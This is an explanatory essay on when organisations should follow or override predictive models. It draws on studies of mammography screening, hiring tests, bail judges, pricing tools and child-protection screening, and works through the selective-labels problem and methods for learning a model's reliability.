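This arrangement protects patients because a wrong score removes only the second of a woman's two readers. In the later study, the version of the software used in the trial gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Suppose a programme finds 600 cancers in 100,000 scans when two radiologists read everything, and a radiologist working alone would miss a tenth of them. About 77 of the 600 would score below 10 and get one reader, who would miss about 8. If the software could clear every scan scoring below 10 without a reader, the programme would save another 90,000 readings but miss all 77 cancers, about 70 more than with one reader.

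A clinic could also give the software less power. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI result. If the software's score was above a set level, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Used this way, the software can only add scrutiny. This arrangement doesn't reduce the number of readings, so it is less attractive to a clinic short of radiologists.

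### Cases outside the limits

The means of enforcing a limit can fail too. Suppose people send the Danish agency 10,000 images, of which 100 don't show documents. If the filter stops 95% of those 100 and wrongly stops 2% of the real documents, it lets through 5 images it should have stopped and blocks 198 real documents. This does little harm if a clerk checks the blocked images, but if the website refuses the upload, 198 people can't register their companies. Robbins reports Floridi's worry that we may end up adapting the world to suit machines, and some of the people who have to adapt will never have agreed to it.

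A filter also does not catch harmful cases that look ordinary. A forged signature on a genuine form would pass the document filter, and the signature checker would correctly detect a signature, because its task does not include establishing who signed.

Conditions can also change while the model stays within its limits. A Danish case worker recalled that many bakeries had once committed fraud, but said it no longer made sense to look for bakeries, because the fraudsters had moved on to flowers or computers. A model trained on the old cases would still receive the same forms and produce the same kind of score, but the scores would become less and less related to actual fraud. The agency's limits would not reveal this, though outcomes analysis could.

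Software updates cause a similar problem. A newer version of the mammography software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The rule about scores of 10 would stay the same, but different women would get the second reader. The update looks like an improvement, although the share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%.

General-purpose systems are the hardest case for this view. Robbins accepted that his approach rules out general AI, which in 2019 he thought was still far off. Organisations now buy language models that accept almost any text and can write almost anything in reply. Nobody can list every possible input, and the buyer usually has no control over the training data.

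Robbins's own argument suggests a partial answer. If the inputs are unpredictable, the outputs have to be safe for any input. An agency could use a language model to sort letters among twelve departments and have its software reject any output that isn't one of their names. A very strange letter would then go to the wrong department, which would be inconvenient but rarely disastrous, provided that someone there reads it.

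The same model could do far more damage if it answered citizens in its own words. It might tell a company's owner that she needn't file her accounts this year. Restricting it to a list of approved sentences would prevent this, but would also prevent most useful answers. The agency could have a clerk check each reply, but this takes time and brings back the problems of human checking. It could restrict the model to a few topics, but the model could still give wrong answers about them. Limiting the damage is more realistic than listing the tasks for such a system, and even more so for agents that act through tools. For example, the agency could promise not to fine anyone who relied on a wrong answer from its chatbot.

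## The view that staff should follow the model by default

Limits like those at the Danish Business Authority leave the final decision to a person, who can overrule the model whenever she disagrees with it. Supporters of following the model by default think she should seldom do so. They argue that if tests show a model decides better than the staff, most of the outputs staff want to reverse will be right, so staff should have a specific reason for reversing one.

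The argument goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he compared predictions that professionals made using their judgment with predictions from fixed formulas, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole or how a student would do at college. In nearly all of the twenty or so studies he found, the formula did as well as the professional or better. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a parole officer's answer may change when he is tired or has just read about a violent crime.

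Meehl compared people with formulas, but in most organisations today the person sees the model's answer and can correct it. In principle, the two together should do better than either alone. Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula. But he worried that professionals would think they had found such exceptions far too often.

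Some companies have acted on this worry. Many industries, including hotels and retail, have moved pricing away from local staff. At the online retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products, though managers monitor the prices and can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. At another company, where sales staff could adjust prices locally, researchers calculated that centrally optimised prices for each market could have raised profits by up to 27%, Columbia Business School reports. No one tested those prices on customers.

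### When overrides improve accuracy

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to investigate a company for fraud. A model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and staff reverse it in 100. If the model was right in 60 of those 100, the staff lose 60 right answers and gain 40, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. If it was right in only 30, they lose 30 and gain 70, and accuracy rises to 94%. In general,

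accuracy with overrides = accuracy of the model + s × (1 − 2q)

where s is the share of cases that staff reverse, and q is the share of those reversed cases in which the model was right. Overrides help only if q is below one half, which means that staff must pick cases where the model is wrong more often than right.

| Of 100 reversed cases, the model was right in | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|
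| 90 (staff pick cases at random) | 82% |
| 60 | 88% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 30 | 94% |

This standard is hard to meet when the model is good. If staff correct 50 of the model's 100 errors, they can reverse only 50 of its 900 right answers without doing worse than the model.

As models improve, it becomes harder for staff to increase accuracy by overriding them. Suppose a model is right in 980 of 1,000 cases. If staff reverse 100 of its answers, including all 20 errors, they also make 80 right answers wrong, and accuracy falls from 98% to 92%. An organisation that installs a better model should therefore expect fewer overrides, and investigate if the number stays the same.

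The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose a screener at a child-protection hotline thinks that missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If the model recommends no visit, she should still send someone whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. She will be right to order these visits even though most of them will turn out to be unnecessary. But if the agency agrees with her weighting, it can lower the score at which the model recommends a visit. Every call would then be handled with the same caution, whichever screener takes it.

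### Hiring managers who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that began to test applicants for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and a proprietary algorithm gave them a green, yellow or red score. The companies encouraged hiring managers to consider the score but let them hire anyone they liked.

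The test itself was useful. The companies introduced it at different sites at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. They estimate that it increased the time people stayed in the job by about 25%. This matters because the companies pay for weeks of training, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

The researchers then examined about 91,000 hires by 445 managers who had the scores, which ranked applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. For each hire, they counted one exception for every applicant in the same pool who had a better score but was not hired. They divided each manager's total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has made four exceptions, because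 she passed over four greens for the yellow applicant. If she had hired both reds, she would have passed over eight better-scored applicants for each, making 16 exceptions. Her exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25%, close to the study's average of 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same site, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Sites that made many exceptions also gained less from the test. The estimated coefficients imply that the test lengthened stays by about 26% at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above average.

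A manager might have made exceptions because the green applicants that month were unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants who were passed over one month but hired later. Greens and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% and 12% longer than the reds did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The managers also don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work. Among the quarter of workers with data on output per hour, more exceptions were not associated with faster work.

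These results are less decisive than those of a randomised experiment would be. The data did not show job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had turned her down would appear to have made an exception. The results held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely, though still possible. Comparing managers who make many exceptions with those who make fewer also does not show that making none would be best, because a manager's first few exceptions may be her good ones. Finally, these managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

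### Car parts that buyers wanted to keep

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes a randomised experiment in which a car parts retailer tested its staff's overrides. Kesavan and Kushwaha published the experiment in 2020. The retailer used a tool that marked slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, based on data such as local car registrations, the weather and each product's sales history. Its buyers overrode more than half of these recommendations.

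For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' overrides on more than 30,000 products in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profits by more than 23%. The overrides reduced profits overall because the great majority of car parts are older products.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did well with new products because they had information the tool lacked. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use. But the buyers talked regularly to manufacturers, who learn early which parts are in demand because dealers order from them to repair cars under warranty. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it fits what buyers told the researchers in interviews, and it would explain why the buyers' advantage disappeared once a product had a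 sales record.

### Bail judges and the minority who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large city in the eastern United States where judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a defendant misses a court date or is arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk from facts such as age and past arrests, then recommends release or detention. It is a simple points system, and the judges had training in how it works. The study therefore doesn't show how judges treat an opaque model, but it does show the effects of judges overriding its recommendations.

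Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges handled 37,855 cases and overrode the algorithm in 18% of them. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may be more lenient than its designers, which doesn't make her worse at predicting misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 85% with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so they estimated this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone. They could do so because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random.

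By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released. If both figures are right, the defendants kept in jail were on average safer than those the judges released, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

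The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

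The 10% figure has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be very small or more than 20%. The judges also had little chance to learn anything that was not in the algorithm's data. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. Judges with more time might find more relevant information, but also more distractions.

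### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Screeners at a child-protection hotline decide which calls need a closer look, and an algorithm shows them a risk score for each call. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

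*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains how the screeners could do this. The system had miscalculated some of its inputs about families' past contact with child welfare services, but the screeners could look up the correct history. Like the loan officer in the case of the repaid debt, they had a fact to check, whereas a bail judge who distrusts an out-of-state address does not.

The result does not show that the screeners' overrides helped overall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and screeners reverse 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. They are four times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one, yet they correct 20 errors and introduce 95.

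Following a model by default can be dangerous. If one of a bank's data feeds breaks, a loan officer who can see the true figures may be the first person to notice, but that helps only if the bank still lets her act on them.

### People and models working together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but better than people alone when people were better than the AI.

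This supports following the model in decisions where it has already beaten the staff. But if an experiment gives participants only the model's information, it can't measure the value of what a buyer learns from talking to a supplier.

Agarwal and co-authors (2023) varied this information in an experiment with professional radiologists. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, an algorithm's predictions made the radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information. Agarwal and co-authors found that the radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight relative to their own reading and treated the two as independent, although both came from the same x-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to give a case to either the radiologist or the algorithm than to have one assist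 the other.

All of these results predate 2025, and models have improved since. The override formula suggests that helpful overrides should be rarer where a better model has replaced an older one, but people can still beat an algorithm at some tasks. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which cases each analyst handles. The researchers randomly gave analysts a list of cases drawn up by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases that analysts completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The researchers also suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases, which raised that share by about 4 points.

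The managers presumably knew things about their analysts that the algorithm did not, such as who was good at which kind of case. Supporters of following models by default could fairly reply that they recommend it only for models that do better than the staff, and this one did worse. But the agency learned this only by running the experiment. If it had assumed that an algorithm would assign work better than its managers, more of its cases would have finished late.

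### What makes staff override less

Zara had good evidence for its pricing tool before most managers used it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that a prototype raised revenue from clearance sales by almost 6% in a 2008 pilot. After Zara introduced the tool more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. According to IESE, managers who more frequently departed from it earned less revenue.

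The managers were used to a rule of thumb, which was to cut prices if the number of weeks needed to sell the remaining stock seemed too long. The tool was designed to maximise revenue over the whole sale, which sometimes meant keeping prices up and selling more slowly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were more likely to depart from its advice when the stock would take longer to sell. Managers of Zara's own stores also departed from it more when they had more prices to set, which is when they had most to gain from delegating. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to depart from it less when they had more prices to set.

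Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the tool maximised, which had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. It then added a reference point for comparison. Together, the two changes raised the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. For example, a manager can't tell whether €400,000 in sale revenue is good, but if she also sees that the company would expect €450,000 from similar stock, she has a reason to question her pricing. Zara did not assign the changes at random, so something else may account for part of the rise.

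Organisations can also win staff over by using what they know. Kawaguchi, an economist, built an algorithm to choose the drinks in vending machines around Tokyo. Each week it picked a selection for each machine, then used the sales to update its estimates (HKUST, 2023). In simulations it could increase revenue, but in a field experiment the workers who stocked the machines were reluctant to follow its advice, even though they had a financial incentive to raise sales. They mainly blamed the extra work (HKUST, 2022). They became more willing to follow the algorithm once it took account of their own sales forecasts.

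Suppose the algorithm expects a machine to sell 60 cans of a new tea and the worker expects 90. If the company gives her forecast a weight of 0.2, the combined forecast is 66. She can see that her opinion counted, and if she knows that a new office has opened next door, the combined forecast reflects that too. The company can also set the weight from her past accuracy instead of letting her decide each time how far to depart from the algorithm's forecast. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite earlier research showing that people are less averse to using an algorithm when they can make small changes to its output.

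Staff can override a model less often without making better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have acted from fear of blame, which is a worse basis for the decision than judgement about the defendant.

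The form of the output can also change decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. A firm that wants staff to follow its model more often could therefore show "approve" or "decline" next to the score. It should do so only if the model is better than the staff at those cases, since staff would probably follow a bad model more often too.

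### Granting discretion selectively

A good reason to override a model is a fact that the model did not have and that clearly changes the likely outcome. The broken leg meets both conditions, and so does a family history that the system has miscalculated. An out-of-state address met only the first. The algorithm did not use it, but it did little to help the judges predict who would miss a court date. Staff who justify an override only by citing information the model lacked have not shown that the information changes the likely outcome. The allocators at Tapestry had even less reason to overrule a moving average, because they relied on a story about data it already included.

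An employer can often predict where staff are likely to know such facts. Suppose a retailer's tool marks 1,000 products for removal, 50 of them new to the market. The retailer would earn €100 per product by following the tool. With buyers' overrides, it would earn €123 per new product and €93 per product on the rest, a pattern similar to that in the car-parts trial.

| Policy | Total profit |
|---|---|
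| Follow the tool for every product | €100,000 |
| Follow the buyers' overrides for every product | €94,500 |
| Follow the overrides for new products only | €101,150 |

Most of the benefit comes from stopping the bad overrides, and the gain over the tool alone is only about 1%. Still, the rule is easy to apply, because the retailer can see how old a product is without understanding the tool. The retailer should check the rule on new data before relying on it, since anyone who divides products into enough groups will find one where the buyers did well by luck.

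Giving discretion to the best people is harder, because luck also makes some employees look skilled. If an employee's overrides are no better than coin tosses, there is about a 10% chance that at least 30 of her first 50 will be right. In a firm with 60 such employees, about six would appear skilled. Angelova and colleagues say that even with more than three years of records, their estimates were generally too imprecise to measure individual judges' performance reliably. Skill did persist on average, though. A judge whose earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's was, on average, about 0.7 points above it in later cases. A firm could use such records to decide whose overrides to review, but wait for many more cases before taking away anyone's right to override.

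An organisation that caps the number of overrides does not have to identify which staff are experts. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel showing that, under some conditions, a firm does best to limit how many exceptions each manager may make. A manager with five exceptions a year would presumably save them for the applicants she felt surest about. This helps only if she is right more often when she feels surer, and the medical students and doctors who received wrong advice about COPD showed that confidence can be a poor guide to accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would restrict those who have valuable information.

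For decisions that depend on facts, a firm could instead require staff to name the fact behind each override and have a supervisor check it. Screeners at the hotline still resisted wrong scores despite its rule on supervisory approval, so such a requirement need not block good overrides. The checks take time, so they suit a few hundred loan applications better than thousands of price changes a week.

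Firms can also ask staff for their knowledge before running the model. George Mason University suggests that the car-parts buyers might choose which products the company stocks, and the algorithm would then distribute them among stores. The buyers would apply what they hear from manufacturers once for each product, and would no longer dispute the tool's choices for every shelf.

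## Whether an organisation can learn from its own records

An organisation that trusts a model too much or too little can learn this from experience only if it finds out whether the model was right, and often its own decision prevents that. Supporters of all five views expect experience to correct the organisation. They expect a hospital that ignores a good model, for example, to keep seeing that the model was right and start to rely on it.

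Suppose a doctor and a machine examine the same scans. In 50 cases only the doctor suspects cancer, and the biopsies she orders find 5 cancers. In another 50 cases only the machine flags the scan. She orders no biopsies for these patients, and 15 of them have cancers that nobody records.

| | Biopsies | Actual cancers | Cancers in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor suspects cancer | 50 | 5 | 5 |
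| Only the machine flags the scan | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The file records 5 cancers that the machine missed and none that the doctor missed. But if she had followed the machine in all 100 cases, she would have found 10 more cancers with the same number of biopsies.

The file does show that the machine rightly cleared 45 patients whom the doctor sent for a biopsy, which counts in the machine's favour. But nobody can tell from the file whether the other 50 patients had 15 cancers or none. More cases of the same kind wouldn't help, because a file ten times as large would show 50 misses by the machine and still none by the doctor.

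### A doctor who never makes up her mind

A doctor who draws careful conclusions from every result she sees can still fail to learn, as de Véricourt and Gurkan show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). In their mathematical model, the doctor knows that her machine is either better or worse than she is, and how accurate each type would be, but not which type she has. For each patient, she goes through four steps:

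1. She and the machine each judge whether the patient has cancer.
2. She combines the two judgements, giving the machine's more weight the more she believes it is the better type. She orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer is high enough.
3. If she orders one, she learns whether the patient had cancer. Otherwise she learns nothing.
4. She uses any result to update her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule. Without a result, she leaves her belief as it was.

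She always does what seems best for the patient in front of her, so she never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

In a hypothetical example, 10% of patients have cancer, and the doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of cancer is at least 12%.

| | Doctor | Better machine | Worse machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers flagged | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Share of healthy patients flagged | 15% | 10% | 20% |

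When she and the machine disagree, she follows her own judgement if she puts the chance that the machine is better below about 48%, and follows the machine if she puts it above about 52%. In between, she orders a biopsy if either of them flags possible cancer.

De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this doctor with two simpler ones. The first always acts on her own judgement but records the machine's recommendation. She eventually learns which machine she has, because her biopsies include both patients the machine flagged and patients it cleared.

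The other always follows the machine, so she sees results only for patients it flagged. Each cancer she finds multiplies her odds that the machine is the better type by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Each false alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Her machine is in fact the better type, and among 1,000 patients it flags 90 with cancer and 90 without. Each pair of one cancer and one false alarm multiplies her odds by about 0.64, so she becomes increasingly convinced that it is the worse type. Her mistake is to ignore the patients it did not flag. The worse type would have flagged 250 of the 1,000, but hers flagged only 180.

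How this doctor's belief changes depends on how common cancer is. If p is the share of patients with cancer, her belief in the machine tends to rise when

p × s × log(s_better / s_worse) + (1 − p) × f × log(f_better / f_worse) > 0

Here s is the share of cancers that her machine flags, and f is the share of healthy patients it flags. With the numbers above, her belief in a better machine tends to rise only if more than about 23% of patients have cancer. Her belief in a worse machine also rises if more than about 44% do.

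The doctor in the main model switches between these two ways of working. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the same two break-even points determine what she ends up believing:

| Share of patients with cancer | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 23% | She never settles the question | She learns that it is worse |
| 23% to 44% | She learns that it is better | She learns that it is worse |
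| Above 44% | She learns that it is better | She may conclude either |

(The table assumes that she requires a higher chance of cancer for a biopsy where cancer is more common, so that it still matters which machine she has.)

When cancer is rare and the machine is better than she is, she starts to trust it while she is acting on her own judgement. Once she trusts it enough to follow it, the false alarms reduce her trust again. She goes back and forth forever, regularly overruling it.

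If cancer is common and the machine is worse than she is, a lucky run of correct flags may persuade her to follow it. Most of its flags then turn out to be cancers because so many patients have cancer, and she trusts it more. If her trust falls early instead, she goes back to her own judgement and may learn that the machine is worse. Which of these happens depends partly on chance.

Regular overruling is therefore weak evidence that staff dislike machines, as the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, points out. But dislike can make the problem worse. In De Véricourt and Gurkan's example with a 10% cancer rate, a doctor who gives each of the machine's errors more than about 1.8 times the weight it deserves stops going back and forth and permanently rejects the better machine. The same bias can also protect her from accepting a worse one.

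In theory, the doctor can learn the truth without extra biopsies if she also updates her belief when she has no result, by comparing how often a better and a worse machine would each have produced the judgements she saw. To do this she would need to know the cancer rate, her own accuracy and the accuracy of both types of machine. A hospital that knew all of this would probably have tested the machine already. The model also assumes that the machine never changes, so a real doctor whose vendor updates it every few months has even less chance of learning the truth.

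### Bail and lending

In bail and lending, too, the decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A court can find its mistaken releases in its records but not its mistaken detentions, and a lender can find the borrowers who defaulted but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The people with missing outcomes may also differ from the rest in ways the data don't show. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) had to address this problem in comparing an algorithm with bail judges. Suppose judges can tell which teenagers belong to gangs and release only those who don't. The released teenagers may then be less dangerous than jailed ones with identical files. Anyone who assumes both groups would behave alike will underestimate the harm from an algorithm that releases more of the jailed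 teenagers.

The problem arises only when the algorithm would release somebody the judge jailed. If the algorithm would jail somebody the judge released, the court has a record of what that person did. Kleinberg and colleagues made use of this. They also used differences in leniency among judges who receive cases more or less at random, as Angelova and colleagues later did.

Suppose two judges each decide 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 12 commit misconduct. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 10 do. A researcher can use the algorithm to choose 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If 5 of those 10 committed misconduct, the remaining 80 include 7 who did, compared with the strict judge's 10. Both groups contain 80 people, and the researcher knows what all of them did because they were all released.

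The study covered New York City from 2008 to 2013. As Chilton reports in *Judges as Referees*, the researchers calculated from past cases that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%. The algorithm ranks every defendant afresh and would release some whom the judges jailed, so these figures must also depend on estimates of what those people would have done if released.

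Other organisations can use this method if their staff differ in strictness and receive cases at random. A hospital could compare doctors who order many biopsies with doctors who order few, if a rota decides who sees which patient. In the two-judge example, though, the lenient judge and the algorithm together chose the final 80, since the judge had already picked 10 people to jail. The hospital also couldn't use the method to learn about a type of case that no doctor biopsies.

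For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes substituting the experts' agreement for the missing outcome when there is reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. If every doctor clears a kind of harmless scar, a model can learn to clear it too. But if the doctors all make the same mistake, the model will learn that as well, and any test based on their agreement will count it as correct.

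### Ways to find the missing outcomes

An organisation can also collect better records from now on. The table compares five ways to do so in the biopsy example.

| Remedy | What the hospital learns about patients whom only the machine flags | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine silently | Who they are | Nobody acts on its warnings |
| Record the doctor's judgement first | What she thought before she saw the flag | Time on every case |
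| Randomly assign the machine to some patients | Whether doctors who see the flags find more cancers | Some patients get the worse method |
| Follow up patients who had no biopsy | How many had cancer | Extra tests or a long wait |
| Log reasons for overrides | Why she rejected the flag | Time, and reasons may be invented |

Running a model silently means storing its outputs without showing them to staff. This is the easiest remedy to justify for an untested model because it changes nobody's treatment. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar exercise with past records. As a graduate student, he advised a microlending company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the system predicted would default, D'Amour could look up what happened, but when an officer had refused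 a loan that the system would have approved, there was no outcome to check.

A bank can at least calculate how much this leaves open. Suppose its silent model would approve 80 applicants whom the officers refused. Count each default as a cost of 1, and each good borrower turned away as a cost of 0.2. If all 80 would have defaulted, following the model would have cost 80 more than following the officers. If all 80 would have repaid, it would have cost 16 less. The gap between the two extremes is

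80 × (1 + 0.2) = 96

Suppose the model would also have refused 70 borrowers whom the officers approved, of whom 30 defaulted and 40 repaid. Avoiding the defaults saves 30 and losing the repaid loans costs 8, a gain of 22. Overall, the model might be anything from 38 better than the officers to 58 worse. To narrow that range, the bank needs either fewer disputed refusals or some evidence of whether those applicants would have repaid.

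Silent running becomes harder to defend the better the model appears to perform. A hospital that stores a warning about a likely cancer without showing it to anyone may later have to explain this to the patient. A doctor could review the stored warnings every week, after her colleagues have made their own decisions, but the test would then no longer be entirely silent.

Asking staff for their judgement before they see the model's output, as in the ScreenTrustCAD study, records what they would have decided alone. The hospital can then tell whether a doctor changed her mind and, if there is a biopsy, whether she was right to. This takes time, and a doctor in a hurry may enter a careless first answer because she knows the model's answer is coming. It also doesn't show what happened to patients she didn't send for further tests.

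Random assignment can get around some of the missing outcomes. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which officers see the model's advice for a random half of applications and decide the rest without it. A person still makes every decision. Suppose each half has 1,000 applications:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 600 | 640 |
| Borrowers who default | 30 | 34 |
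| Borrowers who repay | 570 | 606 |

Because chance decided which applications went into which half, each should contain about the same number of people who would repay. The officers with the model approved 36 more of them, so they must have turned away about 36 fewer, even though nobody can say which rejected applicants would have repaid. At the costs above, the model saves 36 × 0.2 = 7.2 and adds 4 in defaults, a net gain of 3.2. In general,

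change in cost = (1 + c) × change in defaults − c × change in approvals

where c is the cost of turning away a good borrower, relative to a default. The sums ignore chance differences between the halves, which could easily be larger than a gain of 3.2. They also assume that a loan turns out the same however the officer reached the decision. That would be wrong if, say, officers who saw a high risk score also checked on those borrowers more often.

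Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a real criminal justice setting with random assignment, which the car-parts retailer and the Swedish MASAI screening trial also used. Whether random assignment is ethical depends on what the organisation randomises. Few people would object to including a risk score in only some judges' papers, chosen at random, but jailing defendants at random to see whether the model was right about them would be indefensible.

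An organisation has to follow up the cases that staff declined to find out how well the model would do without any human decision. The MASAI researchers did this by counting interval cancers for two years. The hospital in the biopsy example could do it faster by choosing 10 of the 50 disputed patients at random and testing them. If 15 of the 50 have cancer, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 10 does, and on average 3 would. Ten patients are far too few to measure the model's accuracy, but finding even one cancer would show that cancers are missing from the hospital's records. On average, seven patients without cancer would also have a test their doctor thought unnecessary, so an extra scan is easier to justify than a biopsy.

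A bank can learn whether a refusal was right only by making the loan. Suppose it lends to 100 rejected applicants, loses €1,500 on each of the 30 who default and earns €200 on each of the other 70. It loses €45,000 and earns €14,000, so the information costs €31,000. A large bank may consider that cheap, but 30 people now have a default on their credit record from a loan the officers thought they should not have. The bank could limit this harm by making the loans small and choosing applicants just below its usual standard, though it would then learn little about applicants far below it.

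Logs of why staff overrode the model are much cheaper. If a bank finds that overrides citing a repaid debt usually turn out well and those citing an unstable job do not, it can tell its officers. However, it can check outcomes only for applicants who got a loan. The recorded reasons may also be unreliable. In the COPD experiment, one doctor rejected wrong advice on mistaken grounds. A log should also keep the model's output exactly as staff saw it. Without the displayed scores to compare with correct ones, researchers could not have told that the child-protection screeners were resisting wrong scores.

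### Learning where a model is unreliable

So far the question has been whether a model is better than the staff overall. Many AI systems do very well on one task and fail on another that looks almost the same, so an organisation has to learn about each kind of task. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares such a system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it can do, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span under her feet is

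0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

If she can safely cross only spans under 6 metres, the average of 5 metres would mislead her. Adding pylons so that the spans are 1 and 4 metres makes the bridge safer, but she still spends 80% of her time on the 4-metre spans.

The comparison assumes that a published test gives short and long spans equal weight, which not every test does. A companion paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), states more generally that a system does worse in an organisation than on a benchmark (a standard public test) when the organisation's most common tasks are those the system handles worst. Suppose a system is right on 98% of letters and 80% of tables. It will score 89% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but about 84% in a firm whose work is four-fifths tables. Gans therefore wants providers to publish results for each type of task, so that buyers can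 calculate the average for their own work.

Even with such figures, staff have to learn the finer differences by using the system. Gans models a user who always tests the kind of task she is least sure about. After t tests, her uncertainty about the system's error on the task she knows least about is at most

4 × N × G / (t − t₀)

where N is how noisy each test is, t₀ is the length of a start-up period, and G is the most that t tests could reveal about where the system is reliable. G grows faster when tasks differ in more ways. Under one standard assumption about how smoothly reliability varies, halving this limit takes about 2.5 times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, and about 16 times as many if they differ in nine. Gans calls the result a speed limit on learning, though strictly it guarantees that careful testing does at least this well. Still, it suggests why a team that only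 fills in one standard form can learn a system's weak points quickly, while a team that uses the same system for everything may not.

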